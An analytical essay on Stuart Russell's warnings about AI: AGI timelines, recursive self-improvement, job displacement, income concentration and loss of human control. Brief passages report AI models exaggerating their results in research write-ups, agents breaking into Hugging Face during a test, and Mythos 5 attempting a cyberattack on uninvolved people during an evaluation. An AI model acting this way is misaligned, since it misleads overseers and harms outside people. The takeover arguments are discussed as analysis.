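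A fine still comes after the harm, and no fine would matter after human extinction, so Russell also wants developers to prove in advance that a system is safe enough. Companies reply that they can't be required to do something nobody knows how to do. On The AI in Business Podcast, Russell called this a fallacy and said that a company that doesn't know how to avoid killing people should stop. His answer works if the danger is as great as he thinks. If the danger is small, the requirement would forbid a useful technology only because nobody knows how to prove it safe enough, and the harm to innovation that worries van Weel would be extreme.

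Waiting can also make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change while people know little about its effects, but hard to change once they know a lot, because by then they depend on it. Roeland Decorte, a start-up founder who was sceptical of regulation, made a similar point in London when he said it would be "too late" to act once a large company had spread a technology to the public.

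Governments can avoid some of this dilemma by creating a regulator before they settle all of its rules. The regulator could hire engineers, learn how the companies test their models and collect reports of near misses similar to the stuck valve in Ohio. It would need some power to halt a model in an emergency, and it could add detailed requirements as it learned which were useful. The SAFE AI Act's timetable follows roughly this order, with the emergency powers first and most of the rest 18 months later.

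## Whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect before July 2028, and whether that is soon enough depends on when AGI arrives. On The Diary Of A CEO, Bartlett read out forecasts in which Altman expected AGI before 2030, Hassabis between 2030 and 2035, Huang in around five years, Amodei in 2026 or 2027 and Musk in the 2020s.

### What the executives have said themselves

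Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He went further in February 2026, saying at the New Delhi summit where Russell spoke to AFP that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

Hassabis is the most cautious of the five. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. In June he said that in ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to a transcript from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The singularity is an imagined point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow. His remark doesn't imply an earlier date than his Davos forecast.

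Amodei avoids the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a date that has now arrived. Amodei said at Davos that he did not think his prediction would be far off.

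Huang made his five-year forecast in late 2023 and again in early 2024, so it runs out around 2029. The second time, he meant an AI that could pass any test people set for one another. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested counting any system that could build a billion-dollar company as AGI, and Huang told him, "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang added that a huge number of today's agents would have no chance of building NVIDIA.

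Musk has the worst record. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year and would happen no later than 2027.

All five gain when investors believe AGI is close. But most of them see models that nobody outside their companies has used, so ignoring what they say would be a mistake.

### Why Russell expects it to take longer

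Russell gave no date of his own. He said you can't get one from engineering trends, because the companies need a new idea rather than bigger and faster machines, and nobody can say when it will come. He guessed that they already have perhaps a thousand times as much computing power as AGI needs. In *Human Compatible* he tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford, in a speech in September 1933, dismissed the prospect of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

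This makes his prediction that AGI will take longer less comforting. If the obstacle is an idea rather than computing power, people can't tell how close AGI is by watching data centres go up. It could arrive with little warning, and its owners could immediately run a great many copies of it on the computers they already have.

Russell himself also expects human-level AI sooner than he once did. In *Human Compatible* he suggested it was about 80 years away and called this more conservative than the typical researcher's estimate. By December 2025 he thought AGI virtually certain in the coming decades. When Whitworth asked how his worry about an existential threat compared with four years earlier, he said, "It feels quite a lot closer."

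In that interview for The Times, Russell doubted that chatbots built on large language models would lead to AGI. "We may have reached pretty much the plateau," he said, because the companies had used up all the high-quality text. He also put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75%. In January 2026 he explained that the other 25% was his gut feeling about the chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before investors ran out of patience. He did not consider that a happy outcome, because it would mean AGI that nobody knew how to control.

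Russell was less pessimistic about newer "reasoning" models, which use a language model as one component and work through many possible steps towards an answer. He thought these were closer to AGI than language models alone, though probably still not enough to reach it.

### The same machine under different definitions

Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, is AGI by some definitions and nowhere near it by others.

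Huang's test-passing definition is the easiest to meet. Language models were already passing the American bar exam in 2023, and Opus 5.5 would do well on almost any written exam designed for people. By this definition, AGI has arrived or is about to.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Opus 5.5 clearly fails this test, since it did acceptable work on only about 21% of a set of paid freelance projects. A person can do all of those projects at a computer, while much other valuable work requires physical labor.

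Amodei's "powerful AI" is the hardest to judge because Opus 5.5 meets part of the description. It beat experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). The agents had up to 12 hours to improve a program that already worked, and hidden tests measured the result. This kind of test doesn't measure the ability to see that a question is worth asking when nobody else has, which Nobel Prize winners have usually also shown.

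By the definition that Bartlett and Russell agreed on, which includes acting in the world and operating a robot, Opus 5.5 is not AGI.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. A prediction that AGI will arrive "by 2030" therefore conveys very little unless it defines AGI.

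### When AI improves AI

"Fast takeoff" is another name for Good's intelligence explosion. To explain it to Bartlett, Russell imagined a system with an IQ of 150 that does AI research and raises itself to 170, then uses that gain to reach 250. He said IQ was only a crude stand-in. He also assumed the acceleration his example was meant to show, by making the second jump four times as big as the first. But researchers often find the easy improvements early, and later ones take more work.

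Suppose each round of AI improvement doubles the speed at which AI does research, but the next round needs *h* times as much research as the last. Each round then takes *h*/2 times as long as the one before. If the first round takes 12 months and *h* is 1.5, the next rounds take 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5, and in theory an unlimited number of rounds fit into four years. Physical limits would end the series at some point, but perhaps not before the machines were far more capable than us. If *h* is 3, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress continues but there is no explosion. The outcome depends on whether *h* is above or below 2, and nobody has a good measurement of it.

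The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up every part of the research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 40 writing code, 40 waiting for experiments to run and 20 deciding what to try. An AI that writes code ten times as fast cuts the total to 64 days. If it wrote code instantly, the project would still take 60 days. The project would go much faster only if AI made better decisions and learned more from each experiment, or if the company bought more computers.

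Bartlett quoted Altman as writing that we "may already be past the event horizon of takeoff". Altman's wording in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* was more definite: he wrote that we are past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which not even light can return, and Russell took Altman to mean that we are trapped in an inevitable slide towards AGI. Russell's own explanation for the attraction was the $15 quadrillion he thinks AGI would be worth. As AGI gets closer, investors become more willing to pay for the next step, and products such as ChatGPT bring in money along the way.

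This describes investors convincingly, but it doesn't show that the pull is irresistible. Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed a training run, and Russell would have no reason to ask for laws if he thought the outcome was inevitable.

### The plateau that never came

On 20 November 2026, less than a year after Russell talked about a plateau, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann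 Hypothesis*, 2026).

In Grace's survey, researchers estimated that AI would have an even chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, but it took three. The people who build these systems badly underestimated them on this task, so their other long-range forecasts deserve less trust too.

Russell may have been right that the companies were running out of good text, but he was wrong to conclude that progress would therefore stop. The reward-based stage of training doesn't need people to write anything new when a computer can check the answers, as it can for mathematics written in Lean. His warning about language models alone might still hold, since the successful systems are closer to the reasoning models he thought more promising. But they still have a language model at their core, and he had expected the whole approach to need new ideas before it got much further.

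The proof is a single striking result, but broader measurements also show rapid progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and found that these abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the closest look inside a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. When METR included models from every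 developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. This guess matters most for a takeoff, but it is also the hardest part to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify in an earlier leap came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic would not publish the details behind that claim either.

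In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Progress sped up rather than reaching a plateau, but it is less certain that it will keep speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He naively extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the loop that Good described, may be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. A single doubling of speed would fit both versions of the calculation above, the one that explodes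 and the one that fizzles, so telling them apart would require seeing whether the next doubling comes sooner than the last.

### Choosing experiments and having ideas

If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, an AI that learns more from each experiment can partly get around it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. The study compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. To reach the same score, the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Opus 5.5. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

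This is the most worrying evidence for anyone who hopes that a shortage of computers will slow a takeoff, but it is limited. There were so few tasks that the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and each task had only a few experts to beat. The newer models reach a good answer with less computing power, but Jaffe and Sherburn saw no matching break in the trend of the models' final scores, which measure the quality of the best answer they reach.

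In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested something closer to what Russell says is missing by challenging two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the method. They already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent.

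Training methods are easy to score, and the models could run experiments and see the results, so a lack of clear feedback can't explain why they didn't find the idea. Russell's belief that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet is much better supported than his belief in a plateau.

Models are also weak at judging which ideas are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

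Russell described part of this gap in February 2020, when he told the Carnegie Council (2020) that nobody knew how to make machines take decisions over long timescales or build new concepts on top of old ones. Agents now work for hours or days without help, which is real progress on the first problem. The second seems to describe what went wrong in Epoch's test. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance but can't do a plumber's job or reliably tell a promising research project from a poor one is not yet AGI, though it is extraordinarily useful.

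### Whether the bubble has burst

By early December 2026 the bubble had not burst. Anthropic had just gone public, and its share price had risen. The large technology companies were planning to spend more than ever. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. When he wrote, it was growing at an annualized rate of 8 times in 2026. This acceleration suggests that the companies were not running out of useful products.

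However, there are signs of financial strain. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), and the company was still losing money. Russell never said when the bubble would burst, so he could still be right.

A crash might not bring the "decade of respite" he told Whitworth he hoped for. Investors in internet companies lost fortunes after 2000, but the internet kept growing, helped by cheap equipment left over from the boom. AI companies could likewise go bankrupt because competition had pushed their prices too low, while their models kept improving. The respite depends on research stalling, but research advanced in 2026.

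### Forecasts from outside the companies

In late 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that general AI would arrive around 2033. Their definition is demanding, since the system must pass a long conversation test and direct a robot to assemble a model car. They made that forecast before most of the advances described here.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, an AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, brought his median date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November Mowshowitz wrote that METR's findings had led many people to expect AGI sooner, and that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of a very fast takeoff. Many readers thought that scenario far too aggressive when it came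 out in April 2025.

These forecasts suggest a serious possibility that AI will be able to carry out AI research without people by 2030. A machine that can do nearly everything a person can is less likely by then. Russell's "longer" could therefore be correct by his own definition and still offer little comfort, because a system that could do all of AI research would be enough to start the takeoff he fears, even if it couldn't do manual work such as plumbing.

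## What it would mean for machines to replace human work

A machine that could do AI research but not plumbing would put researchers out of work sooner than plumbers. Russell's worry about work is broader, and it applies no matter when AGI arrives or how safe it is.

A machine can replace people by doing a task they used to do, by taking over a whole job, or by leaving them with nothing that anyone will pay them to do. Cash machines took over handing out banknotes, but American banks kept employing many tellers for decades because branches became cheaper to run and the tellers had other things to do. Electronic computers took over the whole job of the people, also called "computers", who did calculations for a living, but those people could find other work. Engines took over nearly all the work that had made horses worth keeping, so the number of horses and mules in the United States fell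 from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Russell fears that machines will replace people as they replaced horses. On The Diary Of A CEO he said that 99% of the world's population could end up "useless" from an economic point of view. He also said that governments were suddenly "staring, you know, 80% unemployment in the face", which describes what ministers are worried about and gives no date. Journalists took him to be predicting something more definite. Kanchwala (2025), in *Massive Job Cut Claim*, reported that he thought AI could eventually automate about 80% of existing jobs. Russell's line about a robot learning surgery in seven seconds came from the television drama *Humans*, in which a clever teenager explains why she won't bother with medical school.

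In the same month, he told Whitworth that he wasn't convinced AI was about to make millions of jobs redundant. He called the evidence that it was useful "pretty mixed", even for routine programming. This is consistent with his remarks on the podcast, which were about AGI rather than the AI of 2025.

### Tools and imitation humans

Russell thinks the trouble starts with how companies build their systems. Language models learn by imitating what people write, so he calls them "imitation humans", at least in their use of words, and says that of course they will replace us. He would rather have AI tools that let people do things they couldn't do alone. In January 2026 he gave the example of programs that predict the shapes of proteins, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and has little to do with AGI.

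Russell pointed out that many modern jobs consist of taking language in and putting language out. A system that has learned to read instructions, write reports and answer emails the way an employee does can replace the employee without the employer having to reorganize anything.

But a machine doesn't have to imitate people to replace them. Electronic computers worked nothing like the people whose jobs they took. Imitation doesn't always lead to replacement either, since a language model trained to imitate human writing usually replaces nobody when it translates a menu for a tourist. Companies also now rely heavily on training by reward, and a model that learned to program entirely by trial and error would compete with programmers just as much as one that had copied them.

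How general the machine is matters more. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) observe that the calculator replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs they retrained for. A machine with general abilities could do those jobs too. This is a better argument for Russell's conclusion than his own, and it explains why the protein programs seem harmless. They do one thing, so they can't take over the rest of a biologist's job.

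### One engineer with a coding agent

Suppose a software engineer uses a coding agent to do the work of five engineers. The agent is a tool for her, but it replaces the other four unless customers want five times as much software.

The effect on engineers' jobs depends on how strongly demand responds to price, or its elasticity. Suppose each engineer can now produce five times as much software. If engineers' pay is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to a fifth. With an elasticity of *k*, customers then buy 5 to the power of *k* times as much software, so the industry needs 5 to the power of (*k* − 1) times as many engineers as before.

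| Elasticity of demand | Software sold, compared with before | Engineers needed for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45 |
| 1 | 5 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224 |

The same agent can therefore more than halve the number of engineers or more than double it. Russell made the pessimistic case in January, when he said that higher productivity doesn't bring more demand in a saturated market, as carmakers found in the 1920s. Software may be further from saturation, since many small businesses would like programs they can't afford. But the engineer who kept her job still isn't safe, because she does the work the agent can't, and the next version may be able to do some of it.

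The same AI agent can help one person and replace another, and it can later replace someone it now helps. This makes it hard to turn "build tools, not replacements" into a rule for manufacturers. A government could favour narrow systems over general ones, but for general systems it would have to look at how employers use them.

### Freelance work that AI can do

The *Remote Labor Index* measures how much paid computer work AI can complete without help. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and three human evaluators compare the results. The agent's score is the share of projects on which most of the evaluators think its work is at least as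 good as the freelancer's and would be accepted by a reasonable client.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupted files or videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, working at high effort, had scored 41.3%, the equivalent of about 99 projects. Russell had called the evidence mixed before this result came out.

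Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to a client, working in a team or doing anything physical, and their final set covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform they mainly used. The 41% score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work, let alone 41% of jobs. The score also counts projects equally, whatever they are worth. The agent that scored 2.5% completed projects worth only $1,720 out of nearly $144,000, or 1.2%, because it mostly succeeded at cheap ones.

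But a machine that fails more often than it succeeds can still take a lot of work away from people. A client could give every project to the AI first and hire a freelancer only when the result was poor. This would be worthwhile if trying the AI and checking its work cost much less than hiring someone. The evaluators took about 11 minutes on average to judge a result, but they could compare it with a freelancer's finished version, which a client wouldn't have.

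### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then compared employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

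They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as it did in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

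This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, and there was no sign that they were dismissing more of them. The gap is easy to miss because layoff announcements don't include graduates who never get a first job.

The study is also relevant to Russell's distinction between tools and substitutes. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether people are handing over a task or getting help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where users mostly got help, especially for experienced workers. The model was the same in both cases, which suggests that whether AI is a tool or a substitute depends at least partly on how people use it.

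None of this proves that AI caused the gap. When the researchers adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who had been to college, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which could plausibly be chance. But education may be part of how AI has its effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The gap is also wider in ADP's records than in national surveys.

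Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). That resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weaker job market in general. The United States has had a general slowdown too, with hiring rates falling at all ages and levels of exposure, but that doesn't easily explain why young Americans' employment rose in one group of occupations and fell in the other.

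These studies support Russell's doubt that millions of jobs were about to disappear. But we can't learn much about AGI from them, and the American figures stop in June 2026, five months before Fable 5.2's score on freelance work.

### New jobs for people

Economists who aren't worried about automation often point out that people have always found new work. Farming once employed most people and now employs a few percent of workers in rich countries, and many of today's jobs didn't exist when workers were leaving the farms. New tasks gave those workers jobs because machines couldn't do them. If a machine can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, inventing the task doesn't create a job for the person.

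A second argument is that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything. As long as machines were scarce, employers would use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on the pay. Horses could still pull carts in 1960, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Similarly, if an employer can rent a machine for $1 to do what a person does in an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $1 for that hour. People could live on that only if machines also made food and housing extremely cheap.

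Many people might prefer to deal with another person. Phones have been able to beat the best chess players for years, but people still watch humans play. Russell shares some of this hope. He expects jobs in which employers hire people "by the hundred" to disappear, and says he would advise his children to do work based on understanding other people, such as therapy or life coaching. He expects such roles to expand dramatically.

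This is reasonable advice for one young person, but as a plan for everybody it has two problems. First, therapists can pay coaches and coaches can pay teachers, but they all need food and electricity too, and if machines produce those, the money goes to the machines' owners. It comes back only if the owners pay enough for human company or a government redistributes it. Second, Russell complained on the podcast that chatbots tell users they love them, and that users become emotionally attached and psychologically dependent. If so, people may not prefer human therapists for as long as he hopes.

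### Who gets the income

If machines produce nearly everything, most income goes to whoever owns the machines, and a few companies may own most of them. Russell asks us to imagine a village that needs a school. The villagers lease robots from an AI company to build it, and then they have to pay the company. But if the villagers produce nothing that anyone wants to buy, they have no money unless somebody gives it to them.

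Russell estimates that AGI would be worth $15 quadrillion in total, rather than per year, which is almost $1.9 million for every person on earth. But economic forces alone would not make AGI's owners share this wealth.

The problem is worse between countries. Russell had met ministers in India who expected AI to speed up their country's growth. He thinks AGI would instead let American companies supply the same goods more cheaply than Indian workers could, and that every country except perhaps North Korea could become "a kind of a client state of American AI companies". The American government could tax those companies and support its citizens, but India's government would find it much harder to tax a business whose machines and owners were in California.

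A country that sells nothing can't keep buying, however low the prices, so the argument needs a further step. Instead of labour, India would have to pay with assets such as land, minerals or shares in its companies, and it would become dependent as it gradually sold them. It could resist by taxing imports or running its own machines. Open-weight models make running its own machines more realistic, but the best of them come from China, so some countries might become dependent on China instead. They would still need chips and electricity. Russell's warning therefore holds best for countries that can't afford much computing power and have little to sell besides labour.

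### Keynes's question

Even if everyone had enough money, they would still have to decide what to do all day. Russell credits this question to the British economist John Maynard Keynes and his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which began as a talk in 1928 and was published in October 1930, during a slump. Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought it was temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

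Keynes thought people had evolved to struggle for a living and might suffer a collective nervous breakdown if they no longer had to. He saw the idle rich of his day as an early example of life without that struggle, and thought most of them had failed to find anything worth doing. He proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes's hundred-year prediction runs to 2030. He was roughly right about wealth, since Britain and the United States are about four to six times as rich per person as they were in 1930, but he was wrong about leisure. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction "far off the mark". Keynes himself gave a likely reason. He distinguished needs that we feel whatever other people have from the desire to be better off than they are, and he admitted that this desire might never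 be satisfied.

Russell told Bartlett that Keynes had predicted a time when nobody would have to work again, a stronger claim than Keynes made. A bigger difference is that the grandchildren Keynes imagined work less because they have enough, and could work more if they wanted to, while people in Russell's future stop working because nobody will hire them. They therefore lose their bargaining power too.

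Russell used to quote Keynes more hopefully. In the World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell On Why The Future Of AI Is In Our Hands*, he said AI could let us live wisely and agreeably and well, "free from the struggle for existence". By December 2025 he was stressing that none of the hundreds of people he had asked could describe such a world. When Bartlett suggested live entertainment, retreats and podcasts, Russell said it sounded like a cruise ship and compared it to the film *WALL-E*, in which humans live on cruise ships in space and have turned into enormous babies. The best attempt he knows of is Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people well. But even there, he said, only a tiny group who expand the civilization's frontier have a real purpose, and everyone else is desperate to join them.

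It isn't clear how much this complaint proves. Russell also told Bartlett that hunter-gatherers would never have believed that their descendants would spend their days in windowless boxes, doing the same thing thousands of times. People are bad at imagining distant societies, including ones that turn out to be possible. And roughly half of all Americans have no paid job at any given time, because they are children, students, retired, looking after relatives or otherwise out of work, and many of them have plenty to do. But Russell is asking for a goal rather than a forecast. He wants someone to describe a future worth reaching before the companies take everyone there, partly because schools and universities change slowly; Oxford, he said, took 125 years to approve a degree in geography.

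### Basic income as failure or freedom

The usual proposal is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Russell calls it "an admission of failure" because it would mean we had found no economic role for people. He accepts that people would need money from somewhere, but he objects to treating the payment as the whole answer.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued almost the opposite in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He valued a basic income because it lets people refuse bad jobs and spend their time on what matters to them. Russell unintentionally gave this view some support. He described hospice volunteers who find it deeply rewarding to keep dying people company, and said people work partly because they want to feel valued. The volunteers are valued without being paid, but they can only volunteer if they have something to live on. A basic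 income would let many more people do the kind of work Russell admires.

Van Parijs's argument is weaker in a world where nobody can earn a living. A worker with a basic income is free because she can turn down a job or take one. If there are no jobs, she depends entirely on whoever sets the payment, and she can't go on strike if they reduce it. Alaska shows how such a cut might happen. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016, when oil money ran short, the governor cut the payment by about half. Alaskans could vote him out, and most of them had other income. People who lived on payments from a foreign AI company would have neither protection, so it would matter a great deal whether they owned a share of the machines or only received an allowance from the owners.

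## How people could lose control of more capable machines

People who lived on payments from an AI company would depend on its owners. If people lost control of the machines, the owners would depend on them too. Russell expects this loss of control by default because he thinks nobody has explained how people would stay in charge of machines more powerful than they are. On The Diary Of A CEO, he imagined asking the chief engineer of a nearby nuclear power station how he would prevent a nuclear explosion, and being told that the team had thought about it but didn't really have an answer.

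### The gorilla problem

Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the position of a species that shares the world with a much more capable one. Here is his argument in steps.

1. Gorillas have no say in whether they survive, because humans are much more capable than they are.
2. Companies are trying to build machines that are much more capable than humans.
3. Whoever is much more capable is in control.
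4. So if the companies succeed, humans will have no say in whether they survive.

The first premise is true, but it doesn't mean that humans want gorillas dead. People clear forests for farms and mines, and gorillas lose their homes as a side effect. Mountain gorillas were down to a few hundred in the 1980s and now number more than 1,000, largely because people decided to protect them. The gorillas had no say in either the decline or the recovery. A species that has lost control may therefore survive, but only if its survival suits whoever is in charge.

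The weak point in Russell's argument is the step from "more capable" to "in control". He defines intelligence as "the ability to bring about what you want in the world". That makes the third premise almost automatically true, since a more intelligent machine would usually get its way in a conflict with us. But it also makes it harder to show that the companies are building such a machine. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows great skill at mathematics, which is different from being able to get its way against governments, armies and eight billion people.

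Less capable people also often stay in charge of more capable ones. A patient can dismiss a surgeon, and a parliament can give orders to an army that could overthrow it. These arrangements work partly because other surgeons and soldiers would step in if one abused their position. If machines were far more capable than everyone, people could turn only to other machines for help. Russell asked Bartlett how we could keep power "forever" over entities more powerful than ourselves, and it is hard to think of an arrangement between people that has been permanent.

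### Skill in the laboratory and power in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the same step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Our brains are much like those of our ancestors who had only stone tools, so most of our power comes from technology. People can use AI to become more powerful too. A machine that does well in a laboratory gains power only as people put it to work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In the meantime, people can limit a system's access, audit it and install automatic shut-offs, as engineers already do with other machines.

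This is a serious objection, because we can influence how machines develop, while gorillas had no influence over how humans did. But it depends on a machine in a laboratory being unable to do much outside it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anybody had put them to work. Something similar happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task during an evaluation of its hacking skills. Neither case came close to a takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that both call for better barriers around tests.

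People may also hand power to machines voluntarily. Russell told Bartlett to pity the chief executive whose board says he must turn his decisions over to an AI system or lose his job, because competitors are already using one and doing better. Each company makes a sensible choice, but after a while nobody knows how to run it without the machine. This can happen even if no machine rebels or has a bad objective.

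Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies that trust AI too much to make expensive mistakes and become more careful. That should happen if the mistakes appear quickly and the company bears the losses. Companies are less likely to become careful if the AI works well for years before failing, or if other people bear the losses. Their argument is much more reassuring if AI spreads over decades than if it spreads over a few years.

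### What King Midas asked for

Russell uses the story of King Midas to make two points, the first about greed. Midas wished for gold and starved, and Russell thinks the companies' pursuit of AGI's enormous value could end as badly for them and for everyone else. He is criticizing the companies' motives here, but even a company with excellent motives could build a machine it couldn't control.

The second point is that the gods did exactly what Midas asked, and he asked for the wrong thing. Russell says that AI researchers long worked in the same way. In what he calls the "standard model", a person specifies an objective, such as winning a game of chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. According to InternetUA, he explained in October 2026 that this was fine in laboratories because the machines there could do so little. A robot that can only roll to the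 lift and greet visitors has few ways to cause a disaster by following an order. In his essay for the American Academy, Russell predicted that the standard model would become less and less workable in the real world, because objectives are so difficult to specify completely and correctly.

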